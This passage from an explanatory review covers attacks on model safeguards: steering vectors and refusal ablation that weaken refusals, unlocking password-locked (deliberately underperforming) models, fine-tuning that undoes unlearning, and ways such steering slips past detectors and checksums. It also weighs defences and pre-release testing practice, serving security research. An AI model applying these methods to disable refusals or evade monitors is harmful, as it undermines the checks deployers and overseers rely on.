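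The method recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, about as much as fine-tuning did. It recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy in two of the models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a third, Gemma 2 9B. Results on writing code were less consistent. On models that also had circuit breakers, the method failed to restore coherent text.

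These results show that changing activations can release an ability as fully as retraining does, at least in models with an artificial lock. They are less impressive as an attack, because Le and colleagues found $v$ and $t$ by running each model with and without its password, and someone who has the password can just type it. However, a direction computed from school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge, so an attacker might only need to see the model perform well on something harmless.

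The models learned nothing new in any of these cases. A fixed vector is the same for every request, so it can add few new facts, and Le and colleagues' edit contains no information about the individual questions. ReFT is harder to classify. It learns from examples and responds to each activation, so in principle it could teach a model a little, but one rank-4 intervention has only about 33,000 trainable parameters. Full fine-tuning can teach a model much more, and the training data need not look harmful. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) studies whether a released model can later acquire a forbidden ability from clean data that doesn't overlap with the data used to protect it.

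In practice, fine-tuning also often just brings back what a model already had. Che and colleagues found that a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy on hazardous biology by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods they tested. One step is unlikely to have taught the models that much biology, so the knowledge was probably still there after unlearning.

Biology knowledge may be hard to remove from a model by cutting its training data. OpenAI roughly halved the text in several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss not to refuse, did the same with o4-mini, which had not had this reduction, and found that the two did about equally well on biology tests. Halving the data evidently made no measurable difference, although removing much more might.

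### Detecting an attack in each setting

A host or deployer can check a model in several ways, but someone who controls the machine can skip or ignore all of them. These checks therefore protect hosted services and deployers who did not plan the attack, but they don't stop a person who downloads a model to misuse it.

The simplest check is for a deployer to compare the weights file's checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, with the one for the official release. This catches abliteration and merged fine-tuning, but not steering vectors or separate adapters. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since legitimate fine-tuning also changes the file. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) studied fine-tuning a model after refusal ablation had been written into its weights. Its subtitle, "Behavioural Recovery Without Weight-Edit Reversal", suggests that refusals can return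 while the edit remains, in which case the checksum would still not match. Customers of a hosted service can't use checksums because they never see the file.

A company that sells steering can cap its strength, which helps against vectors that only work at high strength, such as the one Cao and colleagues took from a model trained on insecure code. But Korznikov and colleagues got harmful answers from random vectors that barely affected the model's general ability, so a cap that preserves ability can still allow harmful answers. The company also has to cap the combined change, because ten vectors of length 1 that point the same way add up to a vector of length 10, even though each one is within the limit.

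Filters on the model's answers are useful to a host because they don't depend on how the attacker weakened refusal. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* points out that such filters can't prevent someone with the weights from retraining the model. Korznikov and colleagues' test of Goodfire's filtered service showed that filters are imperfect even on a hosted service. A filter for dangerous instructions would also miss advertisements or false statements inserted by a vector.

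Rerunning safety tests with the vector active is probably the most useful check for someone installing an add-on, because it examines the system that customers will use. The tests need to include jailbreaks, which revealed damage that direct requests did not in Goyal and Daumé's experiments, and they should apply the vector at the same strength as the final product. A conditional add-on could still pass if none of the tests trigger the bad behaviour.

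### Models trained to notice steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried to train models to report interventions on their own activations. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights on 500 concepts, such as cities or objects. In half of the detection examples, they added a concept's steering vector to the activations at the prompt's last token, about two thirds of the way through the layers, and trained the model to name the concept. In others, they added nothing or a random vector of the same length, and trained the model to report that no concept had been injected.

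They expected this to work because steering moves the activations away from their usual range. In a simple statistical model, how easy an intervention is to detect depends on

$$\alpha \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations normally vary in each direction. If $v$ has length 1 and the activations vary along it independently of other directions, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, this is just $\alpha/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 2$, a push of 1 is half a standard deviation and easy to mistake for ordinary variation, while a push of 6 is three standard deviations and stands out.

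The table shows some of the results on 121 concepts that were not in the training data.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the models falsely reported steering in the main test's 125 unsteered trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. The rate was 4% to 6% on Gemma when the researchers varied the token position. Even at 2%, a service that asked its model whether it had been steered on each of a million ordinary requests would get 20,000 false alarms.

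The larger problem is that the models missed some attacks. Gemma detected 0% of vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2, so an attacker could try to avoid detection by using a low strength. Detection also depended on how the vector was made. Vectors with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 to the training method's vectors were usually detected, but those found with principal component analysis had a similarity of 0.287, and Gemma detected only 1% of them. Gemma also ignored random vectors, as it was trained to do. Korznikov and colleagues showed that random vectors can weaken refusal, so training a model to ignore them leaves a known attack undetected.

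The models' ability to notice steering did not help them resist it. On factual questions, vectors that pushed towards a particular wrong answer succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often on the trained models than on the originals. This was partly because the originals often produced nonsense under strong steering, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened safety even without steering, with Qwen 2.5 32B complying with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. It also lowered Gemma's MMLU score from 73.9% to 51.1%.

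A model that reports steering may not have detected it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering made a small model more likely to answer "yes" when asked about an injected thought, but it increased "yes" answers just as much on an unrelated factual question whose answer was no. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two effects were almost perfectly correlated. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models did better, because they usually didn't report steering when the injected vector was random. But steering at an early layer made Gemma report steering every time, even when nobody had added a vector.

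A model that reports steering could be useful to a deployer who has to trust someone else's inference software. It would currently make a poor safeguard because of the loss of safety and ability. The owner of the weights can also run the original version or train the behaviour away.

### What developers test before release

Che and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance frameworks such as NIST's risk management framework and the EU AI Act increasingly call for risk evaluations, but that most evaluations still only searched for harmful prompts. They note that Meta's published accounts of its safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't mention attacks on the weights or activations. They compare this with engineering, where designers test a building under heavier loads than they expect it to carry.

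According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), testing should take in a fair selection of the changes that an attacker could realistically make to the model, with fine-tuning as one of them. That standard would also cover steering and ablation, but OpenAI describes testing only fine-tuning. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

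The outside check on the study was also about fine-tuning. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's fine-tuning method using an early draft and preliminary results. It did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The lack of an activation test probably mattered little for this release. OpenAI wanted to know how much harm the model could do without its refusals, and fine-tuning had already removed nearly all of them. The omission would matter much more if a developer argued that a model was safe to release because its refusals survive tampering. A fine-tuning test would not check whether they survive ablation, and the results for SEAM and TAR show why that is a problem.

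Tools for broader testing already exist. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) removes a model's safeguards both by fine-tuning and by refusal ablation, then compares its accuracy, refusals and answer quality before and after. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends adding prompt attacks. Ablation is easy to add to a release test, since Kuo and colleagues computed their refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Steering is harder to cover because there is no single vector to test, and the people who deploy the model will keep making new ones.
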